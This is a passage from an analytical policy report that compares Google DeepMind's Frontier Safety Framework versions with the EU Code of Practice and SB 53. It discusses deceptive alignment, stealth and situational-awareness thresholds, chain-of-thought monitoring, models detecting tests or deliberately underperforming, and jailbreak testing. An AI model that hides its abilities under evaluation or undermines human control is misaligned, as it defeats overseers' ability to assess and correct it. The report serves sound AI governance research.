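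This can happen only if the reward is flawed, the model carries an unintended long-term goal into new situations, and the model can plan. Shah and colleagues think that planning ability is very likely to emerge as models improve and that flawed rewards are common. They are much less sure about unintended long-term goals, which they rate between "very unlikely" and "plausible", depending on the model and how people use it.

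The paper gives a good explanation for the change of name. By April, Google's researchers were using "misalignment" for the general problem and "deceptive alignment" for one form of it, so the framework's new heading matched their usage. Their uncertainty about long-term goals is also a scientific reason to treat the thresholds as provisional. In 2025, the company's researchers also developed evaluations of stealth and situational awareness, which Google used to assess Gemini 3 Pro.

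The paper does not explain the cuts. Shah and colleagues recommend both control evaluations and safety cases for misalignment, so Google's researchers still supported those methods in the spring. Perhaps Google considered them too immature for a policy document, or did not want to commit to them publicly.

The paper also does not fully account for the new treatment of AI research. It says AI systems could plausibly speed up their own development in a runaway loop, leaving people "very little calendar time" to notice and respond to problems, which is close to the reasoning in version 3.0. But it still discusses AI research under misuse, as version 2.0 did, and describes the framework as the way Google puts its misuse strategy into practice. Google changed this classification between April and September, and the EU published the final Code in July.

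In version 2.0, Google had already promised a "broader approach" to AI research risks and warned that AI research abilities could make other risks worse. Google drew on its own work for the new safeguards, and version 3.0 refers readers to the misalignment chapter of the April paper for more detail. The Code may have affected when Google reclassified AI research, and perhaps how it explained the decision, but Google already had the idea and most of the safeguards.

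The two texts could also resemble each other because both drew on the same research. When they discuss loss of control, Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Bengio and others, and Bengio helped draft the Code.

### Version 3.1 combines the two risks

In April 2026, Google DeepMind stopped separating working thresholds from illustrative ones. Version 3.1 has a single domain, "ML R&D and Misalignment", and no longer describes any part of it as illustrative. The two research CCLs remain, and Google now says misalignment is one of the risks that may become severe at those levels.

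Google added a tracked capability level below them for stealth and situational awareness, with nearly the same definition as the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Google dropped Level 2, at which monitoring would no longer be enough.

Google had introduced the old Level 1 as a critical level, but with this change it treats the same abilities as a less serious risk. Reaching the level now triggers a definite response. Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, considering the model's abilities, its tendencies and the company's defences. The assessment also covers high-risk internal uses, such as building security systems or automating AI research. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

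Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This brings version 3.1 closer to the Code, which also takes a model's tendencies into account. The decision then depends on how well Google can measure those tendencies, which are hard to measure if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, suggests that Google merged the domains because the two risks involve similar threats and need similar safeguards. The reviewer welcomes tracked levels in general but calls the definition of this one "notably vague" and says it is unclear what evaluations Google would use to decide whether a model has reached it. The reviewer also describes this level as arguably the most important tracked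 level to get right.

The criticism is fair. A model reaches the level when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control, so the result depends partly on how much proof Google demands. Google had already used relevant tests on Gemini 3 Pro, but version 3.1 does not commit it to those tests or give a passing score. The Code calls for measurable tiers, but an outsider could not tell from the published text whether a model had reached this one.

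### How much the law explains

Google's basic approach to loss of control did not come from the final Code, because both instrumental reasoning levels were already in version 2.0 of the framework. An early draft of the Code might have had some effect, but the levels use the vocabulary of alignment research and do not resemble a legal definition. Other developers had been working on the problem for years. Shah and colleagues describe their approach as most similar to one that Anthropic published in 2023, and contrast it with OpenAI's 2022 plan to automate alignment research. A shared research tradition explains this history better than a response to European law does.

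The three verbs in the announcement are the best evidence that Google borrowed from the Code, better than the shared name "harmful manipulation". They show that Google probably had the Code in mind when it presented version 3.0. They are weaker evidence of why it changed the rules, because the framework itself uses different words.

The comparison with the legal minimum is mixed. In version 3.0, Google weakened its explicit thresholds for misalignment just after agreeing to assess loss of control, which would be unexpected from a company simply trying to comply. But it also linked its working thresholds for AI research to human control, as the Code does, which would have helped it show that it had a measurable tier for the risk. Version 3.1 went further by giving misalignment a threshold with consequences, less than four months before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

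Research is therefore the best explanation for the thresholds, the name change and most of the safeguards. The Code probably influenced the announcement, and it may have encouraged Google to treat AI research as a question of human control in September 2025. There is no visible sign that SB 53 influenced this part of version 3.0.

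## The risk assessment steps and the annual review

When Google announced version 3.0, it described loss of control in almost the same words as the Code, but it did not use those words in the framework itself. The framework's account of how Google assesses risks and reviews its own rules does contain whole clauses that match the Code, and none of them appeared in version 2.0. Google also left out several requirements from the same passages of the Code, so it seems to have borrowed from the Code without rebuilding its framework around it.

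### From testing to risk assessment

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. The testing routine already included alert thresholds and response plans. A governance body had to approve the safety case for a model that reached a CCL. But for other models, nobody had to decide formally whether the risk was acceptable, and the word "acceptable" does not appear in the document.

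In version 3.0, Google DeepMind kept the tests but made them part of a three-step risk assessment. It calls the steps "identification", "analysis" and "acceptance determination and mitigations". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the same sequence in its safety chapter, which has ten commitments divided into measures. Commitment 2 covers identifying systemic risks, Commitment 3 analysing them, and Commitment 4 deciding whether they are acceptable. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory takes these steps in order and, if the risk is unacceptable, adds safeguards and starts again.

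The sequence alone is weak evidence of borrowing, because ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, also divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and a final judgment. But it calls the last step "evaluation", while Google and the Code both call it "acceptance determination".

The steps are less alike in their details. To identify each model's risks under the Code, a signatory lists those the model could pose, studies their characteristics, picks out the systemic ones, adds the four specified risks and writes scenarios for each. Google's first step mostly describes work it has already done for all its models. Google names four risk domains, chosen on the basis of "early research" (a phrase kept from version 2.0), and says it keeps looking for others. The main addition is that Google has developed specific scenarios for each domain, as Measure 2.2 requires.

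The analysis step shows more clearly how Google's staff may have worked. Most of the paragraph comes from version 2.0, including two unchanged sentences about early warning evaluations. In a new final sentence, Google says it also reviews "model independent information, external evaluations, and post-market monitoring as appropriate". Version 2.0 already allowed for external evaluators, but the other two items are the names of two of the five elements of risk analysis in Commitment 3. Model-independent information means evidence from outside the model's own tests, such as incident records or expert interviews, and post-market monitoring means watching what happens after release.

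Google did not adopt all of Commitment 3. Measure 3.4 requires a signatory to estimate the probability and severity of harm, even if only with a rating such as "moderate". Google's analysis step measures how close a model is to a CCL and includes no such estimate.

### The matching phrases

The table below compares phrases from version 3.0 with the EU texts. None of these phrases appears in version 2.0, including its overview and footnotes, so the last column gives the nearest equivalent from that version.

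| Subject | Version 3.0 | The Code or the AI Act | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassessing a model | "justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable" is "materially undermined" | "justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" is "materially undermined" (Measure 7.6) | Evaluate models "regularly" |
| Avoiding repetition | "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate" | "previous systemic risk assessments that are still appropriate" (Measure 1.2) | None |
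| Reviewing the framework early | "reasonable grounds to believe the adequacy of the Framework or our adherence to it" | "reasonable grounds to believe that the adequacy of their Framework", or "their adherence thereto" (Measure 1.3) | Review "periodically" |
| Other evidence | "model independent information" | "model-independent information" (Measure 3.1) | "other evaluations" |
| After release | "post-market monitoring" | "post-market monitoring" (Measure 3.5) | "post-mitigation testing" |
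| Outside advice | "external actors, including governments" | "external actors, including governments" (Measure 1.1) | "internal and external experts" |
| Failure of safeguards | "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" (Measure 4.1) | None |
| Source of the risk | "high-impact capabilities" | "high-impact capabilities" (AI Act, Article 3(64)) | "powerful capabilities" |
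| Kind of risk | "systemic risk" | "systemic risk" (throughout both) | "severe risk" |

The closest match is in the first row, where the Code's clause differs from Google's only by a cross-reference and the word "systemic". When this condition is met, the Code requires a signatory to update its report on the model and repeat the full assessment. The Code's examples include changes in the model's capabilities or use, serious incidents, and better evaluation methods. Google instead uses the borrowed clause to explain its own rule, which is to reassess a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The Code would therefore require a new assessment if criminals found a dangerous new use for an unchanged model, while Google's rule would not.

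Google matched the Code's rules on framework reviews in structure as well as wording. Measure 1.3 requires a "Framework assessment" every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if there are grounds for one. The assessment must cover both whether the framework is adequate for the risks and whether the company has followed it. Google promised to update its framework at least once a year, after an assessment with the same two parts. Yet the overview of version 3.0 still contains the old, vaguer promise to review the framework "periodically".

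The phrase "post-market monitoring" is also out of place in Google's text. Google usually writes about deploying models, while EU product law is about placing goods on a market. In version 3.0, the step for updating safety cases is called "Post-deployment processes", but Google writes there that "post-market monitoring" may lead to an update.

Google also changed the framework's opening sentence, replacing "powerful capabilities of foundation models" in version 2.0 with "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models" in version 3.0. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it uses the term in its definition of systemic risk. Google uses "systemic risk" only once, in the passage on yearly updates. It writes about "severe" risk everywhere else, so "systemic risk" looks like a leftover from the text Google's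 staff were working from.

Some smaller edits to the overview fit the same pattern. Google changed "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" to "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks", which is closer to the Code's name for the document. It also changed its statement that developers should involve external parties "where appropriate" to "where required or appropriate", without saying who might require it. Finally, it deleted a warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. A signatory could hardly keep that condition, because Measure 1.2 commits it to implementing its framework whatever its competitors do.

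### What the wording can and cannot prove

Two companies writing safety policies independently would probably both promise regular reviews, but they would rarely use the same long, unusual phrase. Google could have written "reasons" instead of "justification", "arising" instead of "stemming", or "tolerable" instead of "acceptable". Two authors would be very unlikely to make all the same choices by chance, but someone editing with the Code open could easily make them. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the match is if Google worked from the Code than if it wrote independently.

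By this standard, some rows of the table matter much more than others. "Systemic risk" and "high-impact capabilities" are basic terms of EU AI law, and Google's staff could have picked them up without reading the Code. The clauses about a model's justification and about reasonable grounds are much harder to explain unless Google borrowed from the Code. One editor could have added all nine matches at once, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. Together, they are strong evidence that Google borrowed from the Code at least once.

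The dates suggest that Google borrowed the phrases from the Code. They were absent from Google's framework in February 2025, appeared in the Code in July, and were in Google's framework by September. Google may have seen some of the wording earlier, because METR had published a sample framework based on the Code's third draft by 7 April. Google also commented on drafts, so it could have suggested a phrase, although it had not used any of them in its own framework.

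The wording does not show why Google borrowed it. Staff may have wanted to comply with the Code, to make the framework easier for the AI Office to check, or to save time by reusing an existing sentence. The first two motives involve the law and seem more likely for a company that had just signed the Code.

The wording also doesn't show that Google changed what it does. In its announcement, Google DeepMind said that it was going into "more detail" about its risk assessment process and building on its existing evaluations, so it may have been describing things that its staff already did. The report on Gemini 3 Pro, published two months later, relied on early warning evaluations and alert thresholds, both of which were already in version 2.0. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a title close to the Code's "Safety and Security Model Report", but its contents pages still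 divide the assessment of CBRN risk by Google's own critical and tracked capability levels.

### A framework drafted from the Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests what Google might have written if it had started from the Code. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary AI developer and drew "primarily" on the Code's safety chapter. METR last updated the document on 13 August 2025, less than six weeks before version 3.0, and put it in the public domain for developers to use. It warns that the example may not fully comply with the Code.

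METR's example follows the Code much more closely than version 3.0 does. METR uses "systemic risk" throughout, repeats the Code's definitions of the four specified risks almost word for word, and calls its thresholds "systemic risk tiers". The Code requires a framework to describe and justify the "trigger points" at which a developer will run lighter tests during development. METR suggests several, including every doubling of effective computing power and any decision to give a model new tools. Google gives only one example, the end of a training run, and does not justify it.

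METR and Google both write "our adherence to it" where the Code has "their adherence thereto". This is weak evidence that Google used METR's example, because anyone rewriting the Code's clause in plain, first-person English would probably choose the same words. Google may have consulted the example, and version 3.0 cites another METR publication. Even if Google did use it, the influence would still go back to the Code.

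METR's example also shows the limits of drafting from the Code. For harmful manipulation, METR copied the Code's definition, suggested some safeguards and left the risk tier blank for developers to fill in. The Code required developers to set a measurable threshold but did not supply one. Google could draw on its own research when it wrote its manipulation CCL.

Version 3.0 therefore looks like version 2.0 with passages from the Code added. Google kept its own thresholds, tests and vocabulary for the technical parts, and relied on the Code mainly for procedures on when to reassess a model, what other evidence to consider and when to review the rules. A compliance lawyer would be most likely to edit these procedures, and Google's published research offered the least material for them.

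### What Google left out

The most important omission is a forecast of when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far. Measure 1.1 requires one for each risk that the company has set tiers for. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and can use forecasts made with other developers, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's example has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

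Google gives no dates in version 3.0. But its alert thresholds depend on a short-term forecast, because they must warn staff if a model could reach a CCL before the next assessment. To set one, Google needs some view of how fast its models are improving. Its researchers also had experience with longer forecasts. The 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues includes expert predictions about dangerous capabilities, and METR lists it as a source on forecasting for that reason. Google could therefore probably have produced the estimates.

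Google also cut other references to the future. The Code requires an early review if the framework's adequacy "has been or will be" undermined, but Google kept only the past tense. It left out the Code's requirement that the yearly assessment consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. A public forecast could reveal product plans to competitors, and Google might have to explain itself if the forecast turned out to be wrong. Google would therefore have a reason to leave such material out of the published version even if it was trying to comply.

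The second omission is harder to explain by confidentiality. Measure 1.3 requires a changelog with every update, "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". At the end of version 3.0, Google listed only the dates of the two earlier versions. It discussed some of the changes in its blog post, but not in the framework. For example, Google did not mention in version 3.0 that it had removed one of version 2.0's two CCLs for cyber attacks.

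Google DeepMind had explained more in version 2.0, before the final Code existed, using footnotes to say why it had dropped its "autonomy" risk domain and changed its process for deployment safeguards. Google could argue that version 3.0 was its first framework under the Code, and so not an update that needed a changelog. But a company working through Measure 1.3 line by line would probably have added one, since it would have taken very little effort.

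Measure 1.1 also requires a framework to describe who is responsible for assessing and mitigating risk. Google also published less about this than it had before. In version 2.0 it named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, but in version 3.0 it referred only to "the appropriate governance function" and similar bodies.

### Version 3.1's five steps

In April 2026, Google DeepMind replaced the three steps with five. Staff first identify risks, then assess the "inherent" risk, meaning the risk a model would pose without safeguards. They then apply safeguards, assess the "residual" risk that remains, and decide whether it is acceptable. The Code's order differs slightly because a signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable before adding safeguards, and adds them if it is not. In practice, both processes should prevent a release until the company has judged the remaining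 risk acceptable.

The first step is now closer to the Code. Google says it lists potential risks and analyses their characteristics to find those that could be significant or severe, much as Measure 2.1 requires. It also considers models' "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", terms that recur in the Code. Affordances are the tools and settings that determine what a model can do. Google also says more about learning from incidents after release, which the Code requires as part of continuous risk assessment.

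The new glossary suggests that Google was by then drawing on both laws. It describes frontier models as ones that "display significant generality" and can perform "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The AI Act defines general-purpose models in nearly the same terms but refers to "distinct" tasks. SB 53 uses the less common word, "distinctive", in its definition of a foundation model.

In other places Google moved away from the Code. It replaced its one reference to "systemic risk" with "significant and severe risk" and dropped the clause about assessments that are "still appropriate". It also narrowed when a material improvement in a model requires a new assessment. The improvement alone was enough under version 3.0, but under version 3.1 Google must also believe that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

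The five steps do not close the main gaps. Version 3.1 still contains no forecasts of when a model will reach the next level, and its assessment of inherent risk still does not require estimating the probability of harm. Google added a short governance section, which says the company allocates responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", a phrase also found in Measure 8.1. But the section does not say who holds which responsibility. The GovAI team member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it "thin".

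Google came closer to meeting the changelog requirement in Measure 1.3, which covers both how and why the framework changed. Version 3.1 lists six changes but gives a clear reason for only one, stronger security, which is meant to protect against insiders and non-state groups.

Google's list also omits a change to the annual review. In version 3.0, Google promised that the framework "will be updated" at least once a year. This went further than the Code, because Measure 1.3 requires a yearly assessment but not a yearly update. In version 3.1, Google promises only that it "will be reviewed" each year. This fits the Code better, and also SB 53, which requires a yearly review and lets California enforce what a company promises.

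## Risk acceptance criteria

The risk assessment in version 3.0 ends with a decision on whether the model's risk is low enough for Google to go ahead. Risk acceptance criteria are the rules for making that decision. Without them, a company could run every test properly and still release the model whatever the results. The Code requires signatories to write such criteria down, and version 3.0 was the first version of the framework with a section on them. Google probably took the idea and some of the wording from the Code, but its criteria are looser in several ways.

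### What the Code requires

Under Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory must explain and justify in its framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1). It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2).

For each risk, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, unless the risk is one of the four specified risks.

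The company must also leave a safety margin that allows for testers failing to draw out a model's full abilities, the model improving after the assessment, and its safeguards failing. A model that tests just below a tier might therefore still be too risky to release. The company must judge both the overall systemic risk and each risk separately.

If the risk is unacceptable, or likely to become unacceptable soon, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model. It must also withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

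The Code does not set an acceptable level of risk. METR (2025) noted in March that there was no consensus or clear framework for setting one. The drafters let each company set the level but required it to state and defend the rule it uses. Under Measure 7.2, the company must also give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting each model's risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

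### Version 3.0's rules

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind sets different rules depending on which CCL, if any, a model has reached.

| Result of the assessment | Deployment safeguards | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No CCL reached | No further condition | No further condition |
| Misuse CCL reached | Must bring the risk to an appropriate level before external release | Recommended level, or another that Google considers adequate |
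| AI research CCL reached | Same, but also before large-scale internal use | Same |
| Misalignment level reached | No criteria | No criteria |

Google automatically accepts a model that has reached no CCL, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. Google still applies its ordinary safeguards to the model. But where each CCL is set is very important, because if Google raises or removes one, it automatically accepts more models.

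For a model at a misuse CCL, Google considers how far safeguards have reduced the risk, how widely it plans to release the model, what other public models can do, and how often related incidents have happened. For a model at an AI research CCL, it considers the model's tendencies and does not consider other companies' public models when deciding whether to deploy. This makes sense because competitors' models barely affect the danger of Google using an untrustworthy model to build its next one.

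The security condition has two exceptions. Google may accept a lower level of security than it recommends if that level matches the protection other companies give to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared version 3.0 with the Code and found that Google did not specify the measures behind each security level. Google does list examples in footnotes, such as physical security controls and access management, but it introduces them with "may include", so it does not commit to any of them.

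### Wording from the Code's safety margin

Google's framework matches Commitment 4 most closely in its account of what a safety case might consider. Version 2.0 mentioned only "the likelihood and consequences of misuse". Version 3.0 lists more factors, including the chance of Google's safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The Code uses the same three words, in the same order, as an example of what the safety margin must cover.

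The words just before this phrase also closely match. Google refers to "capability improvements after the risk assessment", and the Code to "capability improvements after the time of assessment". Google therefore added two of the Code's examples to its old sentence, in the same order. This is hard to explain unless someone at Google was consulting the Code's text on safety margins.

Google adopted the Code's wording but not its obligation. Under the Code, the safety margin "will" take these uncertainties into account. Google wrote that a safety case for misuse "could" do so, although version 2.0 had described its safety cases as "taking into account" the factors listed there. Google also omitted the second of the Code's three examples, which concerns errors in the assessment itself.

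Google's alert thresholds already provided something like a safety margin, which Google calls a "safety buffer". The buffer covers improvements between assessments, but not the possibility that safeguards fail after the model reaches the CCL.

### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose Google builds a model that could help a criminal group shut down a power grid, and tests show that it has reached the cyber CCL. Google trains the model to refuse such requests. The refusals usually work, but outside testers find a reliable way around them after two days. A competitor already offers the public an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

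Under version 3.0, Google would check that the weights had level 2 security, or at least as much protection as the competitor's. It would then write a safety case covering the refusals, the weakness the testers found, the size of the planned release and the competitor's model. If the governance body decided that the release would add little risk because criminals could already get the same help elsewhere, it could approve the release without waiting for Google to fix the weakness.

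Before Google could make that argument under the Code, it would have to define a higher cyber tier. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and the model has reached the only cyber CCL in Version 3.0. Google would also have to justify how it used the tiers to keep the risk acceptable. The testers' discovery would then count against the model, because the safety margin must allow for people getting around the safeguards. Measure 5.1 also requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust against deliberate attempts to defeat them.

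The Code lets signatories consider what other models on the market, such as the competitor's, can do when they analyse risk. But they must decide whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and an attack carried out with Google's model would seem to be such a risk even if the attacker could have used another model. Google could reply that only the additional risk stems from its model, and the Code does not expressly reject this reading. Google would still have to tell the AI Office under what conditions its justification would fail. One such condition would be the competitor improving its safeguards, which Google could neither control nor predict.

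The two sets of rules also differ before release. Google requires deployment safeguards for a misuse CCL only before external deployment, so it could continue to train the model without them, whereas Measure 4.2 also covers development. The difference is small in this example, because outsiders can misuse an unreleased model only if they steal it, and Google's security condition already applies during development.

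If the refusals had been robust, Google could probably have released the model under either set of rules. The two sets of rules are most likely to lead to different release decisions when Google's safeguards are weak and a competitor's are weaker.

### Rival models as a reason to accept risk

Google had made comparisons of this kind before, but more cautiously. In version 2.0, it said it might lower the recommended security level for a model whose abilities were not meaningfully different from those of other widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, it dropped the condition about severe risks and instead compared its model with public models "that have weaker security applied".

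Google also extended the comparison from security to deployment safeguards. Under the framework, Google can now take other companies' weaker safeguards into account, which partly restores the condition about their conduct that it had deleted from its overview.

The Code also allows comparisons with other models, but on different terms from Google's. Commitment 6 exempts a model from the security requirements if anyone can already download a more capable one. Google's reasoning is similar, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but Google can point to any similar model with less protection, even if that model's weights are not public. For safety, the Code reduces some duties if a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. The company must therefore compare its model with a safe one, whereas Google's clause allows comparison with a dangerous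 one.

### Examples instead of conditions

Google can also accept a risk for reasons it has not listed. It will find a model at a misuse or AI research CCL acceptable "if, for example," the model meets the conditions on safeguards and security. Because this is only one example of how such a model could qualify, it falls short of Measure 4.1, which requires the company to describe how it will make the decision.

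In version 3.1, Google DeepMind removed "for example", which turned the examples into conditions. The law may have prompted the change, since by then California could enforce Google's published commitments and a vague rule might have attracted criticism. But Google could just as easily have responded to the legal risk by keeping the looser wording. The conditions remain flexible because Google kept the rival-model clause and the alternatives to its recommended security levels.

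The lack of criteria for misalignment is a clearer departure, because loss of control is a specified risk. The AI research CCLs have criteria, but those CCLs cover only part of that risk (see the section on loss of control). Version 3.1 partly closed this gap by adding acceptance rules for models that reach the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

Version 3.0 also lacks the method the Code requires for judging a model's overall risk. Google's rule would automatically accept a model that came close to several CCLs without reaching any. The GovAI team member's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, suggests Google could give more detail on how it will assess and communicate overall risk, so version 3.1 did not resolve this.

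### Thresholds with fewer numbers

Google removed most of its existing figures, which a company trying to meet the Code's requirement for measurable tiers would probably have kept.

| CCL | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Substantially increases a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a "mass casualty event" | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
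| Cyber uplift | Cuts the resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with 2024 AI tools | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber autonomy | Drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | Removed |
| AI research acceleration | Makes AI progress substantially faster ("e.g. 2x") than in 2020–2024 | Makes AI progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
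| AI research automation | Automates the whole AI research process at a competitive cost | Automates the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost |

Google does not define "severe scale", even in the glossary it added in version 3.1. It could have used figures, as California's legislators did when they defined catastrophic risk. The gap is more noticeable in version 3.1 because its critical and tracked levels for CBRN differ mainly in whether the harm is "severe" or "significant". The GovAI team member points out that Google does not explain how the two differ in practice.

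The acceleration CCL became harder to apply in two ways. "Historical rates" could mean the average over the last ten years or the last two, which would give very different baselines if progress was already speeding up. Google also changed "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to "has been used", so a model now reaches the CCL only after the acceleration has happened, whereas previously being capable of it was enough. Google can set an alert threshold to give earlier warning, but the new wording still makes the CCL less useful for decisions made before the model is widely used.

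Not every change made the thresholds looser or vaguer. The CBRN CCL now covers attackers with moderate resources as well as those with few. Google can also more easily tell whether a model can do the work of one of its own teams than whether it can automate all AI research. "Expected harm" combines the likelihood and severity of harm, much like the AI Act's definition of risk. In principle, it is a better measure of danger than the cost of an attack, but it is much harder to estimate.

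Google gave no reason in version 3.0 for dropping the cyber autonomy CCL. According to the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached only an alert threshold, and for the other cyber CCL, so Google was not avoiding a threshold the model had already crossed. In version 2.0, Google noted that people with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations. It may have dropped the CCL because such attacks did not seem severe enough for a framework built around severe harm. Without that CCL, a model that could cheaply attack thousands of small businesses now counts as acceptable unless Google judges the harm severe enough to meet the remaining cyber CCL.

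### The missing pause

Google has also gradually weakened what it says about stopping work on a model. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached an evaluation threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or introduce additional protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold until Google had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 has no such sentence.

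Google can still block a release, because external deployment of a model at a CCL requires an approved safety case. The more important loss is that nothing in version 3.0 expressly provides for Google to stop training a model whose risks it cannot yet control, although the security condition does apply to further development. Under Measure 4.2, by contrast, a signatory may continue development only if the risks are acceptable.

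The Code is therefore probably not why Google deleted the promise. Google had already weakened it in February 2025, five months before the final Code. In version 3.0, Google also said it was confident that it could "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks, and in version 3.1 it removed "reliably". The GovAI team member adds that version 3.1 does not identify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

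### Google's case for flexibility

Google defends its approach partly by arguing that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". The Code also aims to support innovation. Under its principle of proportionality, assessment and safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, so a greater risk calls for more scrutiny. This supports lighter treatment of less dangerous models, but gives less support to accepting a severe risk because reducing it would slow innovation.

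Another argument is that the science is too immature for precise rules. Google warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and METR also found that there was no agreed standard of acceptable risk. A figure such as "2x" can look more exact than it is, and Google had offered it only as an example. If Google had found that its old figures were poor guides to real harm, it was right to replace them. However, uncertainty is also a reason for caution, which is why the Code requires a safety margin and endorses the precautionary principle. Immature science may justify a rough threshold, but it is no reason to count a rival's weak safeguards in a model's favour.

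The rival-model clause depends on Google's argument that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This is often true. If criminals can use an equally good model without restrictions, strict refusals by Google will mostly inconvenience honest users.

But the argument works only while the other model remains available and unprotected. For example, if a competitor's model led to 20 serious attacks a year, Google's might add only one because most attackers are satisfied with the competitor's, so releasing it would seem almost harmless. If the competitor later fixed its safeguards, the attackers could move to Google's model, which might then be responsible for most of the 20. The competitor could also use Google's weak safeguards as a reason not to fix its own. If every company reasons this way, each can justify its weak safeguards by pointing to the others'.

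Google could avoid much of this problem by reassessing the risk whenever a competitor improved its safeguards. Version 3.0 lets Google update a safety case after release but does not require it to do so for this reason. The clause is also only one consideration among several, and Google might never rely on it for a dangerous model.

The Code best explains why version 3.0 has acceptance criteria, since version 2.0 had none and the new ones contain phrases from Commitment 4. But the criteria depart from the Code by setting looser conditions and less precise thresholds and by omitting a pause. Google's wish to keep its options open seems to explain these differences better than compliance does.

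### Gemini 4 Argon

Google applied version 3.1's criteria to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, when it could not rule out that the model had reached critical capability levels (CCLs). The framework has one rule for models assessed as not having reached any CCL and another for models that have reached one, but no rule for models whose assessment is inconclusive. The Code's safety margin would favour treating such a model as if it had reached the CCL.

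Google released Argon in stages. It went first to selected cyber defenders through Google's Fairwind Program, as *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide, which suggests why both defenders and attackers would want it. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that these defenders received the model without cyber guardrails, and that developers, businesses and consumers would get access later.

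The early release shows how much the scope of a deployment can matter. Google could not rely on refusals to control the cyber risk, so it had to rely mainly on choosing trustworthy users. Both the framework and the Code allow this. Google treats small, private releases as potentially much less risky, and the Code lists access for vetted users as an example of a safeguard. Version 3.1 lets Google skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release to a small group if the governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

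Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Under version 3.1, Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model at a CCL externally. If Google followed its framework, it must have accepted both the CBRN and the cyber risk by that date.

The contents pages of Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon list tests of how well safeguards cover cyber and CBRN misuse, and of how well they resist "jailbreaks", or attempts to get around them. They also list independent external testing for both cyber and CBRN. For CBRN, Google examined whether the model had recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed, either of which could make a dangerous model look safe. None of the headings on misuse mentions rival models, so there is no sign that Google needed the rival-model clause to justify the release.

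The decision may still have exposed a gap between the framework and the Code. Version 3.1 has no public tier above the CCL for either CBRN or cyber attacks. If Argon had reached those CCLs, or if the safety margin required Google to assume that it had, Google would need higher tiers to satisfy Measure 4.1. Google may have given these to the AI Office privately. The Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August.

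Argon also shows why the missing figure for AI research matters. The report states under one heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and under another that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. The first finding implies that Argon had not reached the acceleration CCL. Under version 2.0, a reader could have compared Google's evidence with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate, but under version 3.1 Google decides both how much acceleration has occurred and how much would count as substantial.

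## Safety cases and large-scale internal use

Google uses safety cases to decide whether its safeguards are good enough for a model that has reached a CCL. Its rules included them before the EU finished the Code. But version 3.0 was the first to extend safety case reviews to large-scale internal use, and SB 53 contains a similar provision, so the safety cases and the extension need separate explanations.

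### An idea from safety engineering

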